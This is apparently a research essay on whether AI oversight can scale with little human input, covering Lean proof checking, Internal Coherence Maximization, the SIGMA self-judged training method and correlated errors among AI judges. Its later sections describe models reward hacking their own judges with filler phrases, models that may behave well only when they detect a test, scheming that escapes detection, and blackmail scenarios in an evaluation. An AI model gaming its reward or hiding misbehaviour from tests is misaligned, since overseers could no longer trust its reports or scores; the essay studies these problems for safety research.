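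People still had to check that the proof was of the right statement, since a proof of something easier would not settle the Riemann hypothesis. Much of that work was already done. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe a project that had put a formal statement of the hypothesis into Mathlib, along with much of the theory around it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that this statement exactly matched the one Alpöge had proved. People must still judge whether the formal statement means what Riemann meant, but they only have to examine a short claim, that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2, and the definitions behind it.

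This comes close to oversight with no new human input. Judging this proof took no labels, and although Lean and Mathlib took years of human work, later proofs can reuse all of it. A proof ten times as long would take more computing power to check, but people wouldn't have to read any more of it.

But this case isn't an example of easy-to-hard generalization. The kernel applies the same rules to every line, whether the proof is trivial or 17 million lines long, so there is no learned judgment that might fail to carry over. Developers can therefore establish correctness in formal mathematics without premise 3, though they still need it for work that has no kernel to check it.

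### Tasks that no program can check

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that a good checker must be accurate, take much less effort than producing the work, and be hard to fool, even for a model trained to fool it. It argues that such checkers exist only where formal rules determine whether the work is correct, as in proofs, running programs and games. This also affects what researchers know about transfer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that the evidence for rewards that work at scale comes mainly from mathematics and code, because checking outcomes there takes little effort.

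Some studies go slightly beyond these checks. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) notes that most reward models for mathematics learn from problems with checkable answers, and finds that they can also help on problems where a simple rule has trouble recognizing a correct answer. It recommends using both rules and reward models, because rules miss partly correct work and reward models make noisier judgments.

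*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training on easily checked problems with training on problems that were hard to check. When a rule-based or similar verifier provided the reward, the easily checked problems led to a score of 39.63, against 35.67 for the hard-to-check ones, where the rewards were less accurate. When a language model was the judge, the hard-to-check problems led to the higher score, 43.41 against 41.18, even though the judge had no reference answers for them. A developer who trained only on problems a program can check would have missed the best result. But these were still mathematical problems with definite answers, so the researchers could tell that the judge had helped.

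The reason for expecting judgment to carry over in mathematics also applies less well elsewhere. A judge can assess a long calculation line by line because one wrong line usually spoils it, and the judge can recognize that line on its own. But each step of a legal strategy or research plan can be sensible while the whole fails because its goal is badly chosen or it leaves out a risk. A model that has learned to check steps on easy cases might not notice such a failure.

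Researchers can study such work while people can still judge it, but that doesn't settle what happens once they can't. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of writing, which models do well partly because people can give reliable feedback on it. Their success at writing is therefore weak evidence of how they will do on tasks where feedback is unreliable. For those tasks, developers could train models on a related task that is easier to supervise and rely on the skill carrying over. But they would need a way to evaluate the harder task to confirm that it had, and they don't have one.

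Predictions offer a partial solution, because people can check them against what happens even when nobody can judge the reasoning behind them. The same paper suggests training models to predict the results of alignment experiments, in the hope that they would also become good at predicting whether an AI will scheme (secretly pursue its own goals) after deployment. Researchers can grade the first kind of prediction by running the experiment. The second kind is harder to grade, because if an AI schemed without being caught, a correct warning would look like a false alarm.

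## Getting a model's own judgment without labels

In the experiments on easy and hard tasks, people supplied correct answers to at least the easy ones, but some researchers have tried supplying none. If a base model already has an accurate concept of "true" or "helpful", developers might get it to apply that concept to new examples, including ones too hard for people to judge. Success would establish the first part of premise 4, that developers can elicit a model's sound judgment without giving it the answers. It would also support premise 3, because guidance as brief as the word "true" might then carry over to harder tasks as models' knowledge grew.

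### How a model labels its own examples

The best-known method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), comes from *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a base model and a large set of unlabeled claims, such as math problems with proposed solutions. Each claim ends with the words "I think this Claim is", which the model can complete with "True" or "False". ICM searches for the set of labels that fit together best.

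It measures fit mainly by mutual predictability. The algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other claims with their labels, and records how probable the model finds the hidden one. It does this for every claim and adds up the logarithms:

$$P(D) = \sum_i \log p\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the labeled set, $x_i$ is a claim, and $y_i$ is its label. A high total means the labels follow a pattern the model recognizes.

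The pattern could be a trivial one. If every label is "True", each is easy to predict from the others. ICM therefore also counts contradictions, $I(D)$, using a simple rule that people write for each task, for example that two different answers to one math problem can't both be correct. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D)$$

where $\alpha$, usually 50, sets how much predictability counts against consistency.

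Trying every labeling of a few thousand claims is infeasible, so the algorithm improves one labeling step by step. It starts with about eight randomly labeled claims. It then picks a claim, gives it the label to which the model assigns the higher probability given the existing labels, and repairs any contradictions this causes. The algorithm keeps any change that raises the score. It also keeps a change that lowers the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search goes on. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start, and the algorithm can also revisit claims it has already labeled. In one test where all the starting labels were wrong, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

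Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works, and hacking them means passing them by cheating. There are sixteen ways to label these claims, but only four if exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true. The table shows scores for three of those four, and for the labeling in which every claim is true. The probabilities are invented.

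| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the others | $50 \times P(D)$ | $I(D)$ | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.70 | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.40 | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The third labeling marks both honesty and cheating on tests as harmless, which fits no familiar idea of harmlessness, so each label is hard to predict from the others. The second reverses every label in the first, and would be correct if the claims had said "harmful". Only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favors the first over the second, so whoever chose that word influenced the result.

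The last row shows why the algorithm has to repair contradictions. Calling everything true gets the best score here despite the penalty (the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order). Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score alone left many contradictions. Their algorithm therefore goes through contradictory pairs one at a time and gives each pair the consistent labels that score best.

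### Matching human labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks: checking solutions to school math problems (GSM8K), spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers (Alpaca), and telling which of two blog posts a man wrote. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters for the math and 70 billion for the rest. The table shows the percentage of test items the model judged correctly after learning from each set of labels.

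| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author's gender | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The reference labels were the correct answers, except on Alpaca, where each was a single human annotator's judgment. ICM came within about a point of the correct answers on the other three tasks and did better than the annotators' labels on Alpaca. On TruthfulQA, it fell moderately short of the correct answers with the 8-billion-parameter model but roughly matched them with the larger one.

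The blog post experiment matters most for oversight because people are bad at the task. Five annotators reached about 60 percent accuracy on the test pairs, against almost 80 percent for ICM, and a model prompted with the annotators' labels also did much worse than ICM. The bloggers had reported the correct answers themselves, so the researchers could grade judgments that their annotators couldn't make reliably. The experiments on easy and hard math had no similar group of people who struggled with the task.

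The researchers also tried a version of ICM on Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's leading models in 2025. Its base model labeled 5,000 pairs of outputs by whether one was more helpful, harmless and honest than the other. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant. This assistant scored the same on average as one trained with production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on math and code.

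But the grader was another reward model, a production-grade one based on Claude 4 Opus. Human labels probably shaped that grader, so the scores mostly measure agreement with a standard Anthropic had already built. They are good evidence that ICM can reproduce such a standard without new labels, but they can't show whether the assistant would respond well where the standard is wrong.

### What the match depends on

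Mutual predictability may contribute less to ICM's success than the method's design suggests. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, by Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, tested simpler methods on the same tasks. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93 percent of the gap between an unaided model and one prompted with correct labels. Random labels can't teach the right answers, but the examples do clarify the task and its format. A second method fed the model's own predictions back to it as examples and enforced consistency. It closed 83 to 100 percent of the gap, and 91 to 99 percent when the researchers used it for training.

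That is encouraging for elicitation, because the model's judgment seems easy to get on these tasks. It also means the tasks were an easy test. With about 30,000 training examples instead of about 2,000, correct labels raised accuracy by roughly another ten points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less or nothing, and some fell to between 50 and 55 percent. Shrivastava and colleagues think the larger training runs taught the models something new, which elicitation by definition can't do. They didn't test ICM at that size.

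They also found hidden supervision on TruthfulQA, where the consistency rule they took from ICM used the correct labels to decide which answers had to match. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong answers, so the rule requires the same label for all four. A model that confidently labels London as wrong therefore labels the other three correctly too, even if it couldn't judge Saint Petersburg on its own. This makes the near-perfect match on TruthfulQA weaker evidence than the match on GSM8K, where the rule only compares the numbers in the answers.

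Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. When they ran the published code on Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. Without correct answers to check against, a developer wouldn't know to stop at the peak.

In the online discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a researcher mentoring this follow-up work said they increasingly doubted that mutual predictability mattered much. Another, who was replicating ICM, gave more credit to the consistency rules and to words such as "truthfulness" and "helpfulness" in the prompts, all of which come from people.

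### Finding a concept and choosing one

Wen and colleagues built one task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined a person who loves poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contains the word "sun", and always counted that poem as the better one. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model had to pick the better poem with no hint of this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

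The model could surely tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing led it to connect this with quality. The researchers would say the concept wasn't salient, meaning the model didn't readily identify it as what the labels were about. Elicitation can draw out a concept that a model has, but somebody must still specify which concept they want. One sentence about the sun would probably have been enough, and a few labeled pairs might have been too.

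Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, show that a group's name can be enough to specify whose values a model should infer. They gave a Llama model survey questions and the name of a country or political group, and used ICM to infer how that group would answer. With the inferred answers as examples, the model predicted a country's majority view on new questions 71.7 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent with real survey answers. The questions were the same for every country, so only the name differed.

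A name works less well when the model knows little about the group. For Nigeria, accuracy was about 37 percent. It rose to 70 percent when the researchers supplied real answers to the four questions the model was least certain about, but to only 42 percent when they supplied answers to four random questions. These results come from single runs on small sets of questions, but they suggest that a few labels can improve accuracy substantially when they settle which concept people mean.

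ICM therefore still needs people to write the task description and the consistency rule, and to choose the examples. Anthropic's summary, *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), acknowledges that the method "does not obviate the need for human input" because it gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves. The researchers envision combining it with a written constitution, a way of specifying behavior that the next section covers. People would then have to check that the model interprets the constitution as they intended.

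Most of this input seems to be needed only once, like SALMON's principles. The interpretation is more likely to need checking again, because each new model may interpret the same sentence differently.

### A Greek exercise

People can also specify a task fairly well and still not get an answer the model is able to give. Daniel Filan found such a case while learning Ancient Greek, when Claude Opus 4.6 kept making mistakes in a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from an early chapter of his textbook. In April 2026 he turned it into a public contest, *My unsupervised elicitation challenge* (Filan, 2026), and invited people who knew no Greek to get a correct answer from the model. They could give it every Greek textbook, but he wouldn't tell them what was wrong.

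Filan later explained in *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* that the trouble was the accents. A Greek word's accents can change with the word that follows. For example, the word for "island", νῆσος, gains a second accent before the word for "is", giving νῆσός ἐστιν. Opus 4.6 made some of these changes and missed others. Yet it had the knowledge, since it got all the accents right when it translated the same passage from English. It could also correct the exercise, but only when someone who knew the rules prompted it about them.

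Filan received a little over 20 entries, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Most entrants had the model check its own work or choose the best of many attempts, and his impression was that this did worse on average than simply asking. One researcher spent about $100 on computing and still failed. Another entrant used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and had other models check the result, which they all rated rigorously correct. But under the rules Filan later published, at least one word was missing an accent. Agreement among the models didn't help because they shared a blind spot, and a method that rewards coherence could reinforce this kind of mistake.

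Anthropic released Opus 4.7 just over a week after the contest began. With reasoning mode on, it solved the exercise on its first attempt. Filan guessed that it succeeded because it was generally more capable, and perhaps also because it split Greek text into more convenient pieces. A reader compared how the two models split the text and found almost no difference in the Greek, so general capability is the likelier explanation.

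On this exercise, the more capable model needed less human input, as the optimistic argument predicts. But Filan had to learn some Greek before he could tell that Opus 4.7 had succeeded. An entrant who knew no Greek would have seen a fluent answer from each model and couldn't have told which was right.

One person objected that the exercise was unclear, because filling in a blank might just mean copying a word from the list. Filan replied that other exercises in the book require changing the words, and that Opus 4.6 already changed some of the accents. Still, the objection shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model can't find the answer or has understood the question differently.

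### When truth isn't the most salient concept

The sun lover's preference was so odd that ICM missed it entirely. Finding a plausible but wrong concept could be worse, because the model's labels would look sensible. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They argue that the usual test sets are too easy, because truth is the most salient feature, true and false examples are about equally common, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties.

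They compared two families of methods, neither of which lets the model reason before answering. One family prompts the model for a judgment with no examples, with randomly labeled examples, or with its own earlier predictions as examples. They used the last method as a substitute for ICM, which required too much compute.

The other family uses probes, which look for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true claims from false ones. Two kinds use no labels. CCS looks for a direction along which the "yes" and "no" versions of a claim get confident, opposite scores, and PCA takes the direction along which the difference between the two versions varies most. A third kind is trained on easy labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and is intended to carry over to harder material. Like the judges trained on easy math problems, it tests premise 3.

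For the first challenge, each math question came with a correct and an incorrect solution, and a line attributing one of the two, chosen at random, to a professor. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. For most methods, extra exclamation points and question marks lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The researchers suspect that the professor's opinion was more salient to the model than punctuation or grammar.

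Political statements caused even more trouble. When the task was to judge whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method's labels matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. When the task was to judge whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched the comment's toxicity at least as closely as its explicitness. In both cases the prompt named the right concept in plain words, so specifying a concept isn't always enough when another one is more salient.

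The second challenge was to pick out rare bad behavior, as a developer monitoring an AI would have to. The data were sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware. Canavan and colleagues measured how often a method ranked a random malicious sequence as more suspicious than a random safe one. Guessing would score 0.5. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, only the probe trained on number comparisons scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter one.

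Unbalanced data didn't always hurt performance. On the math problems, CCS and PCA did as well or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right. The methods that used no labels also did poorly on the command sequences even when half were malicious. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the work, attributes this to salient features such as length.

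The last challenge mixed math solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the math and undecided about the opinions. On the researchers' measure, where 50 percent means equal confidence about both and 100 percent is ideal, no method without the correct labels reached 60 percent. The method that reuses the model's own predictions marked all the politically liberal answers as correct, so a developer who used it to find the truth about gun laws would have received one side's opinion, stated as confidently as a math answer.

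Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined a method that uses no labels with training on easy labeled examples. The other pooled many different probes, hoping that some had found the right concept. Pooled PCA probes resisted the influence of political leaning when used to judge factual accuracy, but still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness. No method, including these two, was reliable on all three challenges.

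The study didn't test ICM or any method that retrains the whole model, and some of its data are artificial. It also left out AIs that deliberately interfere with elicitation, which could be harder to deal with than a misleading professor. The researchers worry most that such failures can go undetected. If a company used these methods to catch AIs breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, it might not learn that the methods had failed until after a disaster.

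### Whether capability lowers the input needed

Greater capability should make it easier to draw out a concept the model already has. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theoretical reason. They argue that the supervision in methods like ICM comes from the base model's original training, so the whole process isn't really free of it. They also prove a guarantee for a related method that prefers answers the base model finds jointly predictable. With $N$ correct labels, and with probability $1-\delta$,

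$$\text{accuracy} \geq 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $G$ grows with how surprising the model finds the full set of correct answers. If a better model finds them a tenth as surprising, developers need roughly a tenth as many labels for the same guarantee. This fits the finding by Mallen and Belrose that larger models can need fewer labels. But the guarantee says nothing when $N$ is zero, and Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture about when learning without any labels gives the same result.

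The methods mostly worked better with larger models. ICM's results on TruthfulQA improved with model size, as did those of the probe trained on number comparisons. In the survey experiments by Mahbub and colleagues, only the largest of six models fully matched real answers about countries, and ICM made the smallest one worse on three of four data sets.

Wen and colleagues trained reward models on 5,000 comparisons labeled by ICM. Accuracy on a standard test was 69 percent with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 79 percent with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet, so a developer satisfied with Haiku's result could have matched it by using Sonnet and no new human labels. ICM slightly beat 5,000 human labels on Haiku but lost to them on Sonnet, mainly because the human labels helped on two hard sets of questions where most of the other reward models were close to guessing. Sonnet also benefited more from human labels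 than Haiku did. The more capable model therefore needed fewer human labels to reach a fixed standard, but those labels would still be useful to a company that wants the best model it can get.

None of this makes the right concept more salient than other concepts. A stronger model can presumably predict better what is true, but also what experts believe and what its users would like to hear. Suppose it assigns each label a probability of 95 percent if the labels follow the truth, and 97 percent if they follow expert opinion. Over 1,000 labels, the product of these probabilities is about a billion times higher for expert opinion, so ICM would choose the labels that follow expert opinion, with no sign that anything was wrong.

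The TruthfulQA result offers limited reassurance. The questions target popular misconceptions, so a model that followed popular belief would have done badly, and ICM did well even allowing for the flawed consistency rule. But experts already know that these beliefs are wrong, so the test can't be used to distinguish truth from expert belief, which is the distinction that matters once a model knows more than experts do.

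There is little direct evidence so far on whether this danger grows with capability. Canavan and colleagues ran the professor test only on the 8-billion-parameter model. Repeating it on larger models would show whether they are more or less easily led, and would take little human effort because the answers already exist.

The base models trained only on old books could help with the harder question about experts. In 1930 most geologists rejected continental drift, although some of the evidence for it was already in print. Researchers could use ICM on a model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier, and see whether its labels for such claims follow the evidence or the consensus. Correct labels would be some evidence that elicitation can produce correct answers that most experts of the time rejected. If the labels were wrong, the result would be hard to interpret, since the model might be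 too small to work out the truth.

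## Training on a model's own judgment, and the human work that remains

The elicitation experiments tested a model's judgment on a fixed set of examples. Premise 4 also requires that judgment to stay correct when a learner is rewarded for favorable verdicts. SIGMA, the Apple and Johns Hopkins method from October 2026, relies on the judgment staying correct more completely than earlier methods did.

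### How SIGMA trains a model on its own verdicts

Zhang and colleagues applied SIGMA to Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They gave it a written specification with chapters on safety, ethics and helpfulness, containing eight principles and the reasons for them. One principle, for example, is to avoid irreversible actions, because people can correct most other mistakes later.

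The model began by inventing 935 situations, using a list of 12 subject areas, from medicine to games, and three sources of trouble: users with bad intentions, malicious instructions in the material it reads, and its own temptation to protect its goals or avoid oversight. It then turned these into pairs of dilemmas that differ in a single fact. In one pair, an AI assistant manages the records of an ecological monitoring project, and its searches run faster if it keeps old data. The project lead approves an analysis that uses the old data. In one version the lead also lets the assistant keep the data for later questions, while in the other the approval covers only a single analysis. The assistant should keep the data in the first case and drop it in the second, so a model that is always cautious gets one wrong.

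For each dilemma, the model wrote a rubric of about five to eight pass-or-fail criteria, a good answer and two bad ones. It then checked that the good answer passed and the bad ones failed, and that neither the rubric nor the good answer conflicted with the specification. It also attempted the dilemmas without the specification and had to fail at least one dilemma in each pair, since it would learn nothing from a pair it could already handle. When a check failed, the model received an explanation and revised the pair. This process produced 7,137 pairs.

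During reinforcement learning, the same model graded the answers. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{rubric}} \times R_{\text{spec}}$$

where $R_{\text{rubric}}$ is the share of the rubric's criteria that the answer meets, and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the share of the relevant parts of the specification that it respects. An answer that meets every criterion but violates half of the relevant parts earns $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$. An average of the two scores would have given it 0.75, so multiplying makes it harder to compensate for a violation by collecting points on the rubric.

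A second version of SIGMA uses imitation instead. The model answers each dilemma 16 times while it can see the specification. The judge discards answers that conflict with the specification and picks the remaining answer with the best rubric score. Training then teaches the model to reproduce that answer, and the reasoning that led to it, without seeing the specification. This resembles Dromedary's "principle engraving" with a grader added.

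### What SIGMA adds to the evidence of 2023

The training text was all single exchanges in which the model describes what it would do, whereas the tests required it to act. AgentHarm gives a model tools and harmful requests, and scores how far it carries them out, from 0 to 100. Agentic Misalignment is the email test with opportunities for blackmail, leaking and lethal choices. Lower scores are better on both.

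| Training of Qwen3.6-27B | AgentHarm | Agentic Misalignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond Alibaba's own | 22.6 | 79.1 |
| Imitating ungraded answers, simpler prompts | 15.5 | 11.6 |
| SIGMA, imitating the answers the judge picked | 14.8 | 3.8 |
| SIGMA, reinforcement learning with both rewards | 14.9 | 9.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, specification reward only | 26.7 | 16.0 |
| The same reward, simpler prompts | 16.4 | 25.1 |

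SIGMA's model also completed as many harmless AgentHarm tasks as before, so it had not simply learned to refuse. It had only read and written about dilemmas, but it behaved better when it had tools and many steps in which to misuse them. This goes beyond what Sun and colleagues could show for Dromedary, whose tests mostly involved answering questions or choosing between answers. SIGMA's reward also did not use the 320,000 borrowed human preferences that SALMON needed.

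However, the fall from 79.1 to 3.8 is weaker evidence for premise 4 than it looks. Most of it occurs in the table's second row, which involved no judge. The model wrote one answer to each prompt with the specification in view, and Zhang and colleagues trained it to imitate that answer without grading it. Apparently the model could already behave well when it read the specification, and training mainly made this a habit, which again looks like elicitation.

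The run with both rewards is a better test, because the model could earn reward from its judge's mistakes. Its behavior still improved, so the judge was reliable enough for the 446 steps of that run, which also penalized the model for changing too much from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues did only one round, and nobody knows yet what happens if the improved model writes new dilemmas, grades itself again and repeats this ten times.

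They take the rise to 26.7 as a sign that the model needs both rewards. That may be right, but each AgentHarm score has a margin of error of four to five points, so a rise of 4.1 could be chance. The specification reward also did much better on AgentHarm with a simpler set of prompts, so the dilemmas may matter as much as the reward. The result is still a useful warning, because with the specification reward alone, misbehavior in the email test fell to 16.0 percent while harmful tool use got no better, so a developer who ran only the email test would have reported a success.

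SIGMA's human input is small but harder to count than Dromedary's. Zhang and colleagues adapted the specification from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and another team's extension of it, and the list of subject areas from earlier research. They also supplied the three threats, a list of ways in which models go wrong, and several pages of instructions. Some of these instructions seem to correct mistakes the judge had made. One clarifies for the judge that the criterion "Proposes publishing the report" requires a good answer to propose publishing, rather than forbidding it. Somebody probably added that line after seeing the judge misread the criterion, much as Sun and colleagues wrote new principles after reading SALMON's answers.

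SIGMA's largest input is the model itself, Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant, presumably with a great deal of human judgment. Dromedary started from a base model, so SIGMA is weaker evidence for premise 1, although it is more informative about premise 4.

Programs and other companies' models scored the tests, and the tests covered only behavior that people could have graded themselves. Zhang and colleagues also note that models may detect when their alignment is being tested. A model that behaved well only when it detected signs of a test would get the same scores as one that always behaved well.

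### The errors that a judge leaves behind

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute explain why good scores might coexist with serious hidden errors. They focus on AI agents that do alignment research, and on tasks that lack clear criteria and where human judgment is systematically flawed. Training an agent for approval on such tasks removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss.

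The same reasoning applies when the judge is a model. Suppose 20 of every 100 answers have a serious flaw, and the judge catches 18 of them. If training eliminates those 18, only 2 of the remaining 82 answers are flawed. But the judge can't detect the flaws in those 2, so it will miss them again if asked to recheck. If such answers are easier to produce than good ones, more training will make them more common while the reward stays high.

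Bowkis and colleagues add that AI agents share training data, methods and often weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes more often than human researchers do. SIGMA is an extreme case, since the judge and the learner start out identical.

Other fields recover from mistakes of this kind because experiments eventually expose them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, until the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers have no equally safe way to discover such mistakes. The decisive experiment would be to give an AI the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, and a developer who is too optimistic about its AI may run that experiment by accident.

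The argument is strongest for work that people can't evaluate. It is weaker for much of what an assistant does, because users will complain about bad recipes and broken code. The argument also depends on how much models' errors overlap, which researchers have measured.

### How far models' errors overlap

Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so a measure of overlap has to allow for chance. A standard one is

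$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two models that are each right 90 percent of the time would match on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82$ percent of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91 percent, $\kappa$ is 0.5, halfway between unrelated and identical. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

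In one study, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to hard exam questions without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, because accurate judges resemble accurate models, but with accuracy held constant the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on the multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model scored 51 percent.

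Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them. If that continues, a developer who replaces human judges with AI will get a less independent check with each generation of models. But this pattern comes from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, and a correlation doesn't establish what causes the trend. Larger judges also generally showed less bias toward models similar to themselves, which should offset some of the danger.

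### Where self-judged training goes wrong

Training can still work at first when the judge shares the learner's blind spots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen base model on school math problems. After each solution, they asked the same model "Is the answer correct?" and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90 percent, almost exactly as fast as when the reward was based on the true answers.

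As training continued, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to write solutions that its judge marked as correct, using filler such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer" or repeating the final answer many times. Stopping in time would have avoided the collapse, but knowing when to stop required the true answers.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied rewards more like SIGMA's. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using an AI judge that scored answers against rubrics. At regular intervals, they had three stronger models check the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine. In a typical error, the judge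 accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements.

With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent and didn't trend upward. This is the most encouraging result for premise 4, because it shows that judgment can remain about as reliable under training pressure as it was at the start. But that judge had about 17 times as many parameters as the model being trained. A company training the best model in the world has no better model to use as a judge, and in SIGMA the judge and the model being trained are the same size.

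The better judge also didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of medical prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent when they didn't. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, because it's easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can mislead.

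SIGMA's specification reward may help here, since it applies to every answer, even when the rubric leaves something out. But the same model writes the rubrics and interprets the specification, and a model may be better at some parts of judging than at others. *DRACO* (2026), a study of agents that includes SIGMA's Qwen3.6-27B, tested what is lost when the model in training replaces GPT-5.4 as the judge. The model in training applied a rubric nearly as well as GPT-5.4, but that was the only one of the judge's three jobs it did well.

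### Varied judges and spot checks

Rentschler and Roberts tried averaging the verdicts of four judge models from different companies. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed, because the learner found empty phrases that most of the judges rated highly.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, shows why adding judges may help so little. He asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their votes with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent judges that a panel of $k$ is worth is

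$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Here it was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18. With the same correlation, even a thousand would be worth less than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent, while nine independent judges of that quality would have reached about 94 percent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong on about one item in eleven.

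Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But the nine models also provided only as much evidence as two independent judges on a different test, choosing the better of two answers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to 3.51 judges, and reports that changing the model family or the prompt's wording did not remove the shared errors. A varied panel is worth having, but a developer shouldn't treat its unanimous agreement as proof.

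Spot checks with true answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the judge the correct answer for 1 percent of the problems, accuracy fell only slightly over long training, and with 10 percent it remained stable. This supports the optimistic view that a little human input can have a large effect. But the experiment used a small model on school math, and someone has to know the answers to the checked problems. On problems beyond human judgment, a developer would have to check easier examples and hope that this keeps the judge accurate on the rest, which raises premise 3 again.

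Spot checks also require a continuing supply of new human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that adjusted an AI judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80 percent of a sample from 15 software projects. On the full set of 54 projects, agreement was 51.9 percent. Once people have used a sample to improve a judge, they need a fresh one to measure how good the judge is.

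AI judges can reduce the number of fresh human labels needed to evaluate a model, but only to a point. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge is no more capable than the model under evaluation, correcting its verdicts with human labels can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. If estimating a model's error rate takes 1,800 human checks, using the model as its own judge could bring that down to 900 at best, so people would still have much of the checking to do.

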